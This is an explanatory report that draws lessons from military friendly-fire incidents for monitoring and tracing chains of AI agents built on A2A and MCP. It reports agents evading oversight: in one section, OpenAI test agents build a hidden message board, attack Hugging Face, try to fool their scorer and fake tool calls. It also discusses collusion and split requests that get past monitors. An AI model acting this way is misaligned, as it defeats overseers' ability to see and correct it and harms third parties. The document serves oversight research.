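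Suppose ten aircraft are in the area and a ship's screen shows 12 tracks. Nine of the aircraft have a track, and two of those nine have a second one. The remaining track matches no aircraft. Of the nine tracked aircraft, seven have the right identity, one is unknown, and one has two tracks with conflicting identities. One aircraft has been on screen for 30 minutes under four successive track numbers.

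| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 9 of 10 aircraft | 90% |
| Clarity: tracks per tracked aircraft | 11 ÷ 9 | 1.22 |
| Clarity: tracks that match nothing | 1 of 12 tracks | 8% |
| Continuity: number changes for one aircraft | (4 − 1) ÷ 30 minutes | 6 an hour |
| ID correctness | 7 of 9 tracked aircraft | 78% |

The picture is 90% complete, but the officer in charge has no reliable identity for three of the ten aircraft. One isn't on the screen, another is unknown, and the third has two labels.

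The task force also defined commonality as the share of tracks that every unit holds with the same number, position and identity, and noted that it typically falls as more units join. Commonality measures only whether units agree, so if a destroyer labels a friendly jet hostile and every other unit accepts the label, the track still counts as common.

Most of the measures require knowing where the aircraft really were. Engineers can arrange this in a simulation or on a test range. Elsewhere, they have to estimate by comparing units with one another or checking whether one unit's picture is consistent over time. An overseer of agents could similarly measure what share of jobs a log records, how many appear twice, and how many change identifiers halfway through. The first measure would require information from outside the log.

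### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the nine did any damage. Patriot crews also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

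The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, found that Mode IV "performed very poorly". Many training exercises had exposed the problem, and the board's task force was puzzled that no robust repair had followed. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in an area with about 60 Patriot fire units, so crews and their computers had millions of chances to mistake a friend for an enemy. With three million chances, even one error per million would mean three misjudged friendly aircraft.

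Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and AWACS radar aircraft were also far from sharing a single picture of the airspace, according to the Defense Science Board. They lacked the necessary links, and their software could not reliably match one system's tracks with another's. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Its closest connection was to a battalion headquarters, and even that was sometimes poor.

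Patriot also ran largely automatically. That would suit a heavy missile attack, when people might react too slowly, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

US Patriot units fired in only 11 engagements, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a report for the Army Research Laboratory, points out that friendly fire made up 18% of these engagements. That figure matters more to the person approving a launch than the tiny share of all flights that were hit (two in 41,000), because that person needs to know how often a target the system treats as a threat is a friend. With so few engagements, the underlying rate could be well above or below 18%.

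The crews had little idea of this risk. Operational tests had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified aircraft, Hawley writes, but operator training did not cover this. Army culture encouraged crews to react quickly and trust the system without question, and training consisted mostly of drills. People took part in the decision to fire but had little practice in judging whether the computer was wrong, so giving them more control would have done little without better training.

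### The lost Tornado

The Tornado was returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq late on 22 March 2003. As it descended towards its base, the computer at a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for this class were broad because they had to cover missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent fitted them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and got no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

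*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) summarises a Royal Air Force inquiry into why nobody recognised the Tornado as friendly. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no data link to battalion headquarters. They had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The battery had not loaded the Mode I codes that coalition aircraft were using, and the missing link probably made them harder to obtain. This left Mode IV as the crew's only electronic means of identifying friendly aircraft. Their Mode IV equipment worked, but the inquiry deduced that the Tornado's had failed, most likely because of a power fault that the cockpit might not have displayed.

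The inquiry concluded that a better view of the air picture would probably have helped the crew identify the Tornado. This is good evidence that a connection can improve oversight, though it is a judgement about something that did not happen. The inquiry also cited the broad missile criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training and the route that planners had set for the aircraft, but it found no fault with the soldiers.

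The Tornado's IFF had passed a ground check before the flight. The head of Strike Command, who reviewed the inquiry, recommended that every aircraft also complete a successful challenge and reply after take-off. Companies that run agents could similarly send a test message through the monitoring channel at the start of a job and confirm that it arrives.

### The USS Gettysburg

The unit that shot down the Tornado had no data link. The US Navy cruiser Gettysburg had one in December 2024, but both the link and the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system were unreliable. The cruiser was in the Red Sea protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman from missiles and drones fired by Yemen's Houthi movement.

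Link 16 and the identification friend or foe (IFF) system had both been failing for weeks. Link 16 had regular outages. The IFF system sometimes displayed old data or failed to match replies with tracks from another sensor network, according to passages from the Navy's investigation in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The cruiser was in charge of the group's air defence but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group.

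According to the Air Force Times account of the 152-page investigation, the carrier launched strikes on Yemen at about 5 p.m. Greenwich time on 21 December. Link 16 went down at about 6 p.m. and came back just after 9 p.m. The Houthis responded sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new shift took over in the cruiser's command centre while the jets were returning, and that nobody on it knew the IFF was faulty. The crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed. Two F/A-18 Super Hornets still in the air appeared on their screens as unknown, and the crew took them for cruise missiles.

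At 11:25 p.m. the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks on what others had identified as a missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Between 11:25 and 11:26 the cruiser fired two missiles. The crew of one jet ejected before the first missile hit it, and the second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ writes that calls to cease fire went ignored or unheard, so other people may have tried to stop the firing.

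The investigators cited distractions on watch and an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. The three-hour Link 16 outage can't explain the shooting by itself, because the link had been back for more than two hours. But the investigators also listed a fault in how the ship handled PPLI, the messages in which jets report their own positions. IFF was failing too, so neither of the usual ways of recognising a friendly aircraft was dependable. The crew treated the missing identities as evidence about the jets, but their own equipment was the more likely cause.

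The Navy puts more weight on training and teamwork. Its public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites too little joint training, too little "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group, and does not mention Link 16 or IFF. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that investigators concluded watchstanders across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting, and that the admiral in command should have stopped the second shot. The two explanations are compatible, because working equipment would probably have shown the jets as friendly, and a group with more practice together might have questioned the targets even without it.

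The IFF fault affected more than one ship. TWZ reports that a Navy officer told reporters the interoperability problem was "across the board", and that a colleague said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shooting to correct deficiencies in the Aegis combat system. A monitoring screen for agents could mislead its users as the Gettysburg's did if one company's feed stopped and the screen showed no activity instead of warning that data was missing.

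Friendly fire has continued in the 2026 war with Iran. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports that three American F-15s went down in friendly-fire incidents early in the war, and that an F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December after what the US military called "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (CBS News, 2026) describes the F-15 shootings as a Kuwaiti friendly-fire incident. The F-16 investigation is still under way, and without published findings on the causes, none of these losses is evidence for or against data links.

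### The Black Hawk helicopters

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, where a coalition was enforcing a no-fly zone. All 26 people aboard died. The coalition used one Mode I identification code inside the zone and another outside it. The helicopters were inside the zone but using the outside code, while the F-15s were checking for the inside code.

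The part the code mismatch played in the deaths is uncertain. The president of the Air Force's investigation board concluded that it had prevented a reply, but GAO called this conclusion erroneous. A later Air Force analysis found that, given how the pilots said they had used the system, they should have received a reply during some of their challenges whichever code the helicopters had set. The analysis could not establish why they received none.

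The crew of an AWACS aircraft monitoring the zone knew that the Black Hawks were in the area and could have saved them by telling the F-15 pilots. The pilots twice reported unknown contacts to the AWACS, but nobody on board told them about the helicopters. The helicopter crews could not hear the conversation because they were on a different radio frequency. Each F-15 pilot then made one visual pass, probably too fast and too far away to see the markings, and the lead pilot mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters.

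The AWACS also carried an officer with the authority to stop the attack. A week earlier, an officer in the same role had ordered F-15 pilots to abandon an interception, and they had ignored the order at first. On the day of the shooting, the officer on duty knew about the interception but did not intervene because he did not expect the pilots to act so quickly. A better radio or IFF code would not have fixed that misjudgment. After the shooting, the coalition began listing helicopter flight times in the daily flying orders, where fighter pilots would see them.

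### Benefits of the shared picture

A list of accidents can't show that these links do more harm than good, because investigators write reports about the jets that crews shoot down, not the far more numerous jets that a shared track protects. Mock combat provides a better comparison. In the 1990s the US Air Force flew F-15s with and without Link 16 against the same kinds of opponent, in more than 12,000 flights. Daniel Gonzales and colleagues at RAND report in *Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (2005) that in daytime fights, pilots with Link 16 shot down about eight opponents for each loss, compared with about three for pilots who had only voice radio. Pilots with Link 16 could see where their wingmen were and whom they were targeting without having to ask. These results measure success in combat, not oversight, but both depend on knowing who is where.

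A data link also lets commanders see most of what their subordinate units see, so they can question a decision before it becomes irreversible. With only voice radio, they have to piece the situation together from spoken reports, each of which takes time. The data link's advantage disappears if commanders see the same wrong label on a contact as everyone else, or if nobody speaks up about a doubtful one.

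Digital systems also leave recordings. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Crew members had reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. Navy investigators led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty examined the data tapes from the ship's combat system, which had correctly recorded the aircraft's altitude, and found that it had been climbing steadily in a civilian air corridor. They suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted how the crew read the data. Without the tapes, the investigators would have had little evidence to check the crew's memories against.

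The track number may have added to the confusion. The Vincennes first assigned the airliner the number 4474, while a nearby frigate, the Sides, assigned it 4131. The ships were sharing tracks over an older data link, and the software merged the two under 4131. Some later analysts argue that 4474 then went to a distant American warplane that was descending. Anyone on the Vincennes who used the old number to check the airliner's altitude would have seen the warplane's instead. This would explain the reports of a descent, but it remains a hypothesis about which number people used. A log of what each operator had on screen, as well as what the radar measured, could have tested it.

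Recordings are also often incomplete. Several teams investigated the 2003 shootings, but the Defense Science Board noted that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes. The battery that shot down the Tornado had been cut off from the wider network, so no other unit could have kept a full record of what its crew saw.

### Labels that travel with data

A track carries an identity but says little about who may see it or pass it on. NATO addressed that problem for documents, emails and other files with two standards. STANAG 4774 defines a machine-readable label that states how sensitive a piece of data is. STANAG 4778 defines how to bind a label to the data it describes. Suppose an officer at a NATO headquarters writes a report that Australia, a partner but not a member, may also read. Simplified, the label looks like this:

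```xml
<ConfidentialityLabel>
  <PolicyIdentifier>NATO</PolicyIdentifier>
  <Classification>RESTRICTED</Classification>
  <Category TagName="Releasable To">AUS</Category>
  <CreationDateTime>2026-11-03T02:14:00Z</CreationDateTime>
</ConfidentialityLabel>
```

The officer's software can put the label inside the file, wrap the label and file together, or store the label separately with a reference to the file. It can also add a digital signature covering both label and file. When someone tries to send the report to a network in Australia, a gateway checks the label against that network's rules and releases or blocks the file. If an insider has replaced the label with a less strict one, the signature no longer matches. The standard also permits linking the label and file without a signature, which helps against accidents but not against deliberate tampering.

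In the airline rebooking, the travel company could similarly put the traveller's $200 limit in a label, sign it together with the request, and require every later agent to pass it on. The payment firm's software could then check the charge against the limit automatically.

Binding has limits that would matter more for agents than for officers. A signature proves that nobody has changed the label, but the author may have chosen the wrong one. The signature also covers only the exact data that the author signed. If an analyst summarises the report, the summary needs its own label. Agents constantly summarise and rewrite what they receive, so a chain of three agents might break the binding twice before the payment.

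### Known members and strangers

All of these military systems require someone to decide in advance who can join. A unit can't join a Link 16 network without the right cryptographic keys, and planners assign its time slots before the operation begins. Mode IV works only between aircraft and units that have loaded compatible codes. Governments test new equipment for compatibility before certifying it. But closed membership did not prevent the shootings, because a member with a broken transponder or the wrong code looked the same as an outsider.

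A company can close its agent network in a similar way by keeping a private registry of partners and issuing credentials to each. The military experience then applies fairly directly. But A2A also lets a company publish an Agent Card on its website for agents it has never dealt with. No authority has issued keys to all of those agents, and an open network lacks even the vetting that GuardDog got past to obtain medical records.

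The members of a military network usually also share a commander. The US Navy could relieve the Gettysburg's captain, pay for repairs across the fleet and publish the investigation. The three companies in the rebooking chain have no shared commander and may not agree to share their logs after a failure.

In another respect, agents are in an easier position than air-defence crews because they can usually wait. A crew that waits too long to identify an incoming contact may lose the ship, which is why the Patriot crews learned to fire early. A payment agent that gets a request from an unknown agent can usually refuse it or wait for a person to check, which causes a delay.

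## What can a monitor see when agents use a common protocol?

A payment agent can hold a doubtful charge until a person checks it, but only if something marks the charge as doubtful. In the rebooking example, the travel company could look for such charges at a gateway on the edge of its network, which its agents' messages to the airline and the payment firm pass through. These messages are encrypted, so the gateway can read them only if it is one end of the encrypted connection.

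### One task at the gateway

The travel company's agent asks the airline's agent to rebook the traveller by Friday noon for at most $200 extra. The gateway can read the sender's credentials, the receiving agent's address and the sentence itself. The airline's agent then opens a task, and the gateway sees updates like this one:

```json
{
  "statusUpdate": {
    "taskId": "task-7c2",
    "contextId": "ctx-19",
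    "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_WORKING"}
  }
}
```

The context identifier groups this task with related ones, such as a later request for an aisle seat. Because every A2A task uses the same short list of states, a simple program can raise an alert when a task has been in the "working" state for an hour. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the states also allow checks on whole tasks. For example, the travel company could hold every completed rebooking above a certain price until someone checks it. Version 1.0 of A2A added a way to list tasks by context and state, up to 100 per page, and Ghumare thinks this makes the protocol suitable for an operations console. An agent may list only tasks the caller has permission to see.

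The seat search happens over MCP inside the airline, so only the airline can watch it. *GatewayBench* (2026), a comparison of seven MCP gateways, describes a gateway as a single endpoint between an agent and all the servers whose tools it uses. Through its gateway, the airline can read the tool's name, the arguments and the list of flights returned. It may still have trouble matching the search to the travel company's request, because neither MCP nor A2A has a built-in identifier for a job that spans several agents (*A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination*, 2026).

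| Item | What a gateway can read | What the message leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The travel company's credentials | Whether the traveller asked for this |
| Receiver | The airline's rebooking agent | Which other agents the airline uses |
| Request | Friday noon, at most $200 extra | Whether the limit includes taxes |
| Tool call (airline only) | `search_seats`, Lisbon to Boston | What the tool's code does with the request |
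| Task state | Working, then completed | Whether the airline issued a valid ticket |
| Result | A Thursday flight for $140 more | Whether a cheaper seat was available |

An observer who can't decrypt agents' messages can sometimes still tell what kind of job the agents are doing. *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (2026) reports a test in which a program sorted 200 jobs into five kinds using only the volume, timing and order of their MCP traffic. It was right 99% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers had constructed the jobs to be distinct, so real traffic would be harder to sort. The technique would be available to competitors as well as to overseers who aren't allowed to read the messages.

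### One format to decode

A parser is a program that turns messages into fields a monitor can use. With private connections, someone has to write a separate parser for each link, because one airline might send the extra fare as a number of cents and another might put it in the third line of a text file. With A2A, one parser can extract the task identifiers and states from every partner's messages.

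A common parser also fails everywhere at once when the format changes. A2A 1.0 broke every parser written for version 0.3, according to Ghumare. For example, the state "working" became "TASK_STATE_WORKING". A monitor that counted failures by looking for the old word "failed" would find none after the upgrade, which might give its users false confidence. One repair to the parser fixes every link, but partners upgrade at different times, so the monitor has to parse both versions for a while.

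A monitor also can't rely on the shared format to learn what an agent or tool actually does. In A2A, an Agent Card describes a skill with a name, tags and examples, but the protocol does not define what they mean. Two airlines can both offer "rebooking" when only one of them will refund a fare difference. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) notes that an MCP tool may return any text or data, with no required field for evidence or confidence. An MCP server can also run code that does not match the tool's description. If `search_seats` also copied each passenger's name to an advertiser, the airline's gateway would see an ordinary seat search.

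### The nuclear case study

Dave and colleagues reduce this ambiguity by adding a vocabulary for nuclear licensing to A2A. An `information-request` is a quick factual question, while an `rai-content` message carries formal questions, which under current practice take 60 to 90 days per cycle. A program can read one field to tell them apart, letting the first kind through and holding the second for a human reviewer. Each message also carries a confidentiality label, and a neutral host keeps a signed log of everything that passes between the two organisations.

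In a mock review of fault-detection software for a sodium purification system, the regulator's agent asked about the software's detection settings, then asked a follow-up question, and received both answers in under two minutes. In a second exchange, it asked how the applicant had validated the software. The applicant's agent replied that validation reports were available on request. When asked for the results, it replied that the formal test reports were incomplete and had not been through independent quality review. The regulator's agent then drafted a formal question and waited for a person to approve it.

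Both replies had the same valid type, `information-response`. An audit logger could detect that the applicant had answered, but only a follow-up question revealed how much was missing. The typed fields help route a message to the right person, who still has to judge its contents.

The pilot was a single demonstration, and the researchers built the agents on both sides. Neither agent was trying to deceive the other, and the researchers did not measure how often a logger or reviewer caught a mistake. The projected savings of 50–77% come from a cost model that uses the researchers' own estimates of how much work agents could automate. The shared log also leaves out what happens inside each organisation, where one agent handles outside messages and passes questions to specialist agents. If a specialist found the right figure and the first agent copied it wrongly, the log would contain only the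 wrong figure.

### What A2A conceals on purpose

A2A by design hides an agent's memory, plans and tools from the agents it works with. Google's 2025 version of the specification lists "opaque execution" among its guiding principles. The A2A project's README gives security and the protection of intellectual property as reasons, and IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* adds data privacy.

Companies have good reasons to keep their agents opaque. The airline's agent may know how far the airline will cut a fare to keep a customer, which the travel company would want to know. An attacker who could read the agent's instructions and list of tools would find it easier to manipulate. Opacity also lets each company design its agents independently. The airline can replace its AI model or split one agent into three without requiring its partners to change anything, as long as the card and the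 messages keep the same format.

An overseer outside the airline, however, cannot see why the airline's agent made a particular choice. Suppose a seat was available for $90 extra, but the agent chose one for $140 extra because it earned the airline more. The travel company sees only that the task was completed within the traveller's limit. The agent's written reasoning might state the motive plainly, but only the airline can read it, and the airline has little incentive to complain.

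### Misleading text in a valid message

The travel company's agent now writes to the payment firm's agent, "The traveller has approved a charge of $1,400." The credentials are genuine and the message follows the specification. It doesn't show that the traveller set a $200 limit, because that limit was in a message to another company. The sending agent may have misread the fare or been manipulated. Like the hospitals that received requests marked "treatment", the payment firm can't tell from the message alone whether the claim is true.

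A monitor that uses an AI model could read the sentence and flag $1,400 as a strange price for a changed ticket. But it would need the traveller's original instruction to know that the charge was unauthorised. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes the related point that someone has to ensure the limits set in an A2A delegation apply to the MCP tool calls that follow. Neither protocol does this automatically.

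Someone can also split a harmful request so that each part looks innocent. Suppose a man wants to find a former partner who is hiding from him. One of his agents asks an airline to confirm her flight, another asks a hotel whether it is expecting her, and a third asks a car hire firm when she will collect her car. Each company sees a plausible question from a customer's assistant. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes this kind of splitting and argues that a monitor needs to look at all the agents' records together. It also notes that a monitor can see only what its owner controls, so another company's agent is a black box to it.

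*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this a "population-scale monitoring gap". A company can watch its own agents perfectly and still miss a pattern they form with other companies' agents. The paper proposes requiring companies whose agents work together to share incident reports. Those reports would warn the hotel about the man's next attempt, but would probably come too late to stop the first.

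### Where to put the monitor

A monitor inside the agent has the closest view. The airline can read its agent's reasoning and may catch a bad plan before the agent acts on it. But the airline can't use this monitor to read the reasoning of the travel company's agent, or to tell whether that agent's request was honest.

A gateway can compare messages from all of a company's agents, which helps with split requests, but it sees only the traffic that goes through it. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), a book by an IBM architect, proposes a design in which every action an agent takes must carry a verified authorisation. This guarantee holds only if every path to action passes through a working checkpoint. The book is conceptual and reports no measurements, but the same condition applies to any gateway. If the airline's agent can also send email through a separate connection,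 a complete log of its A2A messages will contain none of the emails.

Gateway operators must also decide which outside servers to connect to, often with little information. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) distinguishes three levels of inspection. Anyone can read a server's catalogue entry, and connecting to the server reveals a little more. The deepest level, a security analysis of the server's tools, is possible only if the server lists them without a login. Requiring a login therefore makes a server harder for outsiders to check, even though it also protects the server from them.

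The receiving service, such as the payment firm, sees a request and can refuse it, whichever route the request took. It knows its own business well enough to notice that a customer has never spent $1,400 on a ticket change before, but it usually doesn't know what the customer originally asked for.

### How well monitors detect misconduct

Many monitors are AI models that score what an agent writes or does. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing groups of agents, includes one that receives a single message or tool call, with no history, and returns a suspicion score between 0 and 1. By default, the software blocks anything that scores 0.5 or more. Lowering this threshold would catch more harmful actions but also block more harmless ones. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) found a trade-off between missed cases and false alarms in most of the AI monitors it tested.

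Monitors have trouble with missing context even with only one agent. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025), all four monitors were better at recognising harmful written requests than harmful sequences of actions on a computer. The researchers suggest that a single step, such as a click, reveals too little about its purpose. Newer models made better monitors in their tests, so the scores are probably out of date.

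Dividing work among several agents can make harm harder to detect. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) studies teams in which specialist agents each produce a piece of the work and a final agent assembles and runs it. The attacker spreads malicious code across the pieces so that each looks safe, and the harm appears only when the final agent combines them. A monitor that reads one piece at a time therefore sees little evidence of the attack. This is a reason to monitor the agents together, which is difficult when the pieces come from different companies.

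Collusion, or agents secretly working together, is harder still because the agents may communicate where the monitor can't see. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) tests monitors on groups of agents that hold four rounds of public discussion and then vote between two options, while some members collude through a private channel. The monitor sees the public messages and the activations, which are the numerical signals inside each model as it writes. Its score depends heavily on what counts as a success. Identifying the colluders after the vote may help an investigator, but it can't protect the vote.

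A monitor may need to read agents' activations because agents can collude without writing anything suspicious. Rose and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained detectors on the activations of agents that had been told to collude. The detectors worked only partly on agents that began colluding without instructions, which is the case an overseer would worry about more. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) proposes looking for pairs of agents that share more concepts internally with each other than with the rest of the group. This comparison relies on the agents being copies of the same model, but the airline, the travel company and the payment firm may well use three different models. A2A also gives none of them access to the others' activations.

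All of these are laboratory experiments. How often a gateway would catch misconduct in live traffic between companies is still unknown.

### The agents that built their own channel

In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. Some set up a message board in a shared store of software packages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool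 it. Many of the agents had test tasks that were impossible to solve honestly.

A gateway that logged every A2A and MCP message would have missed the board, because the agents ran it over neither protocol. A standard channel helps an overseer only if the agents use it. But this case does not show that agents prefer a secret channel to a monitored one, since OpenAI had not given most of these agents any way to talk to each other. In other work, OpenAI's agents cooperate through an approved tool, and the company believes that training them to do so led some to improvise when the tool was missing.

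The agents would have had a reason to avoid a monitored channel, though. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, and some worked on ways to falsify them. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained tool calls the agents had faked. The fakes that the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. An overseer therefore can't assume that a record of an agent's actions is accurate if the agent can reach the system that makes the record.

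The volume of transcripts was also a problem. The investigators had more than a thousand very long ones and six days on site, so they had AI agents do most of the reading, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. The agents made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. A company with a busy gateway would similarly have to choose between reading very little and trusting another AI model to read the rest.

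OpenAI had several early warnings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that staff traced it to the board but decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board. Their team rebuilt the package store, which happened to erase the board. The tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built another board.

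Hugging Face, the target, cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later. OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the attack until 20 July. Hugging Face could see that someone was in its systems, but OpenAI had the records needed to find out who it was and why.

OpenAI was not running the monitors that read its agents' reasoning on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It reached that conclusion afterwards, when it knew what to look for, so the monitors might do worse on an unfamiliar kind of misconduct. Still, the agents were often candid in their reasoning, and some wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside their task. When agents from different companies work together over A2A, each company can read only its own agents' reasoning.

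Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI systems can do. OpenAI's experience only partly supports this, because its staff detected the message board but underestimated it.

A company can look for hidden routes by comparing its gateway's log with the recipient's records. If the payment firm received 52 charge requests from the travel company's agents in a day and the gateway logged 50, at least two requests bypassed the gateway.

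## Can an action be traced back through a chain of agents?

To find where a wrong charge came from, someone has to follow that one job from the payment back to the person who asked for it, using the records of every company in between. Comparing totals can show that two requests bypassed a gateway, but it can't show the source of a single charge.

Suppose this time the airline's agent arranges the payment itself. It finds the traveller a seat for $140 extra, within her $200 limit, and asks the payment firm's agent to charge her card. The payment firm's agent charges $1,400. The traveller complains, and all three companies show an investigator their logs.

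| Log | Entries about this job |
|---|---|
| Travel company | 14:02, traveller asks for a rebooking, at most $200 extra. 14:02, request sent to the airline's agent, task-7c2. 14:05, task-7c2 completed. |
| Airline | 14:02, request received from the travel company, task-7c2. 14:03, seat found for $140 extra. 14:04, charge request sent to the payment firm, task-p88. |
| Payment firm | 14:04, request received from the airline to charge $1,400, task-p88. 14:04, card charged. |

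Both sides of an A2A task have its identifier, so the investigator can match the travel company's log with the airline's, and the airline's with the payment firm's. But nothing in the airline's log connects task-7c2 with task-p88, and the airline's agent may have handled 60 other rebookings in the same few minutes. The investigator can't match the two tasks by amount, because the error was in the amount.

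Even if the airline connects the two tasks, the payment firm still can't tell who authorised the charge, since its log lists only the airline's agent and it never received the message with the $200 limit. The airline recorded that its agent asked for a charge but not the amount, so nobody can tell whether that agent wrote $1,400 or the payment firm's agent misread $140.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a similar case. A user asks for a cheap flight, the request passes through a booking agency's agent to an airline's, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Without linked records, the user can't tell which of the three agents was at fault, or whom to ask for a refund. The paper is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical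 standards. Any engineer can submit a draft, and this one has no official standing.

### An identity for each agent

Many logs can't show that an agent was involved, because users give agents their passwords. The OpenID Foundation, which writes standards for logging in, gives examples from its members in *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026). Private equity firms have AI assistants that search email and documents under a partner's login before an acquisition, and insurers' agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The logs attribute this work to the human. The foundation doesn't estimate how common the practice is. Its most important recommendation is that agents have their own credentials, linked to the person or organisation they act for.

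*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that agents need their own identifiers, tied to the identity of whoever operates them. NIST expects this to be harder with consumers' agents than inside companies. A shop has little control over a customer's agent, and if the customer has shared a password with it, the shop may not be able to tell the agent from the customer.

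It is also unclear what counts as one agent. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, notes that engineers have often blurred the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it. If the airline runs 500 copies of its rebooking agent, the name "airline rebooking agent" is enough for a refund claim, but an engineer looking for the cause needs to know which copy handled the job and what instructions it had at the time. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) proposes giving each agent a unique, short-lived identity so that an audit trail points to a single agent.

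Alan Chan and colleagues made a similar choice in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). They propose giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session. They compare this ID to the registration of a particular Boeing 747, which also leads to information about other aircraft of the same type. Someone dealing with an agent could use its ID to look up the agent's safety certificates or find out whom to contact if the agent malfunctions. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most warranted where an agent can have a large effect, for example by moving money.

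In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and another group of colleagues place IDs within a wider set of shared systems outside the agents. These systems are meant to attribute actions to agents and their users, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm. The paper treats an ID as separate from identity binding, which ties an agent or its actions to a legal person. The distinction matters to the traveller because an ID for the airline's agent would help her only if it led to a company that could refund her.

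A dishonest operator would have little reason to adopt IDs voluntarily. Chan and colleagues suggest that others could demand them. The payment firm, for example, might refuse charges from agents without an ID. That would keep out anonymous agents, but it wouldn't have stopped GuardDog, which was a known company when it gave hospitals a false reason for wanting their records.

### A token that names two parties

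OAuth is a standard that lets a person give software access to an account without revealing a password. The software gets a token, a digital pass that it sends with each request. If the token names only the traveller, the request will look in the payment firm's log as if she made it herself.

An extension called OAuth token exchange, published in 2020 as RFC 8693, fixes this by putting two identities in one token. Darinor (2026), in *Your Agent Is Impersonating You*, explains that the "sub" field names the person who delegated the work and the "act" field names the agent acting for that person. The security blog also asserts, without any figures, that most agent systems still don't use it. A token for the $140 charge might contain:

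```json
{
  "sub": "traveller-381",
  "aud": "payments.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "airline-agent-204",
    "act": {"sub": "travel-agent-17"}
  },
  "authorization_details": [
    {"type": "card_charge", "currency": "USD", "max_amount": "200.00"}
  ]
}
```

The "aud" field identifies the service that may accept the token. The outer "act" identifies the agent making the request, and the inner one identifies the agent that passed on the job. To get this token, the airline's agent proves its identity to an authorisation server, a program that issues tokens, and sends the server the token it received from the travel company's agent. The server checks both and signs a new token for use with the payment firm.

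In token exchange, a server may issue a token without an "act" field, which leaves the agent indistinguishable from the person. RFC 8693 tells recipients to base access decisions only on the person and the current agent. Earlier agents are listed only for information, so the payment firm should not refuse the charge because it distrusts the travel company's agent. The list of earlier agents is only as reliable as the servers that wrote it, since the agents don't sign it.

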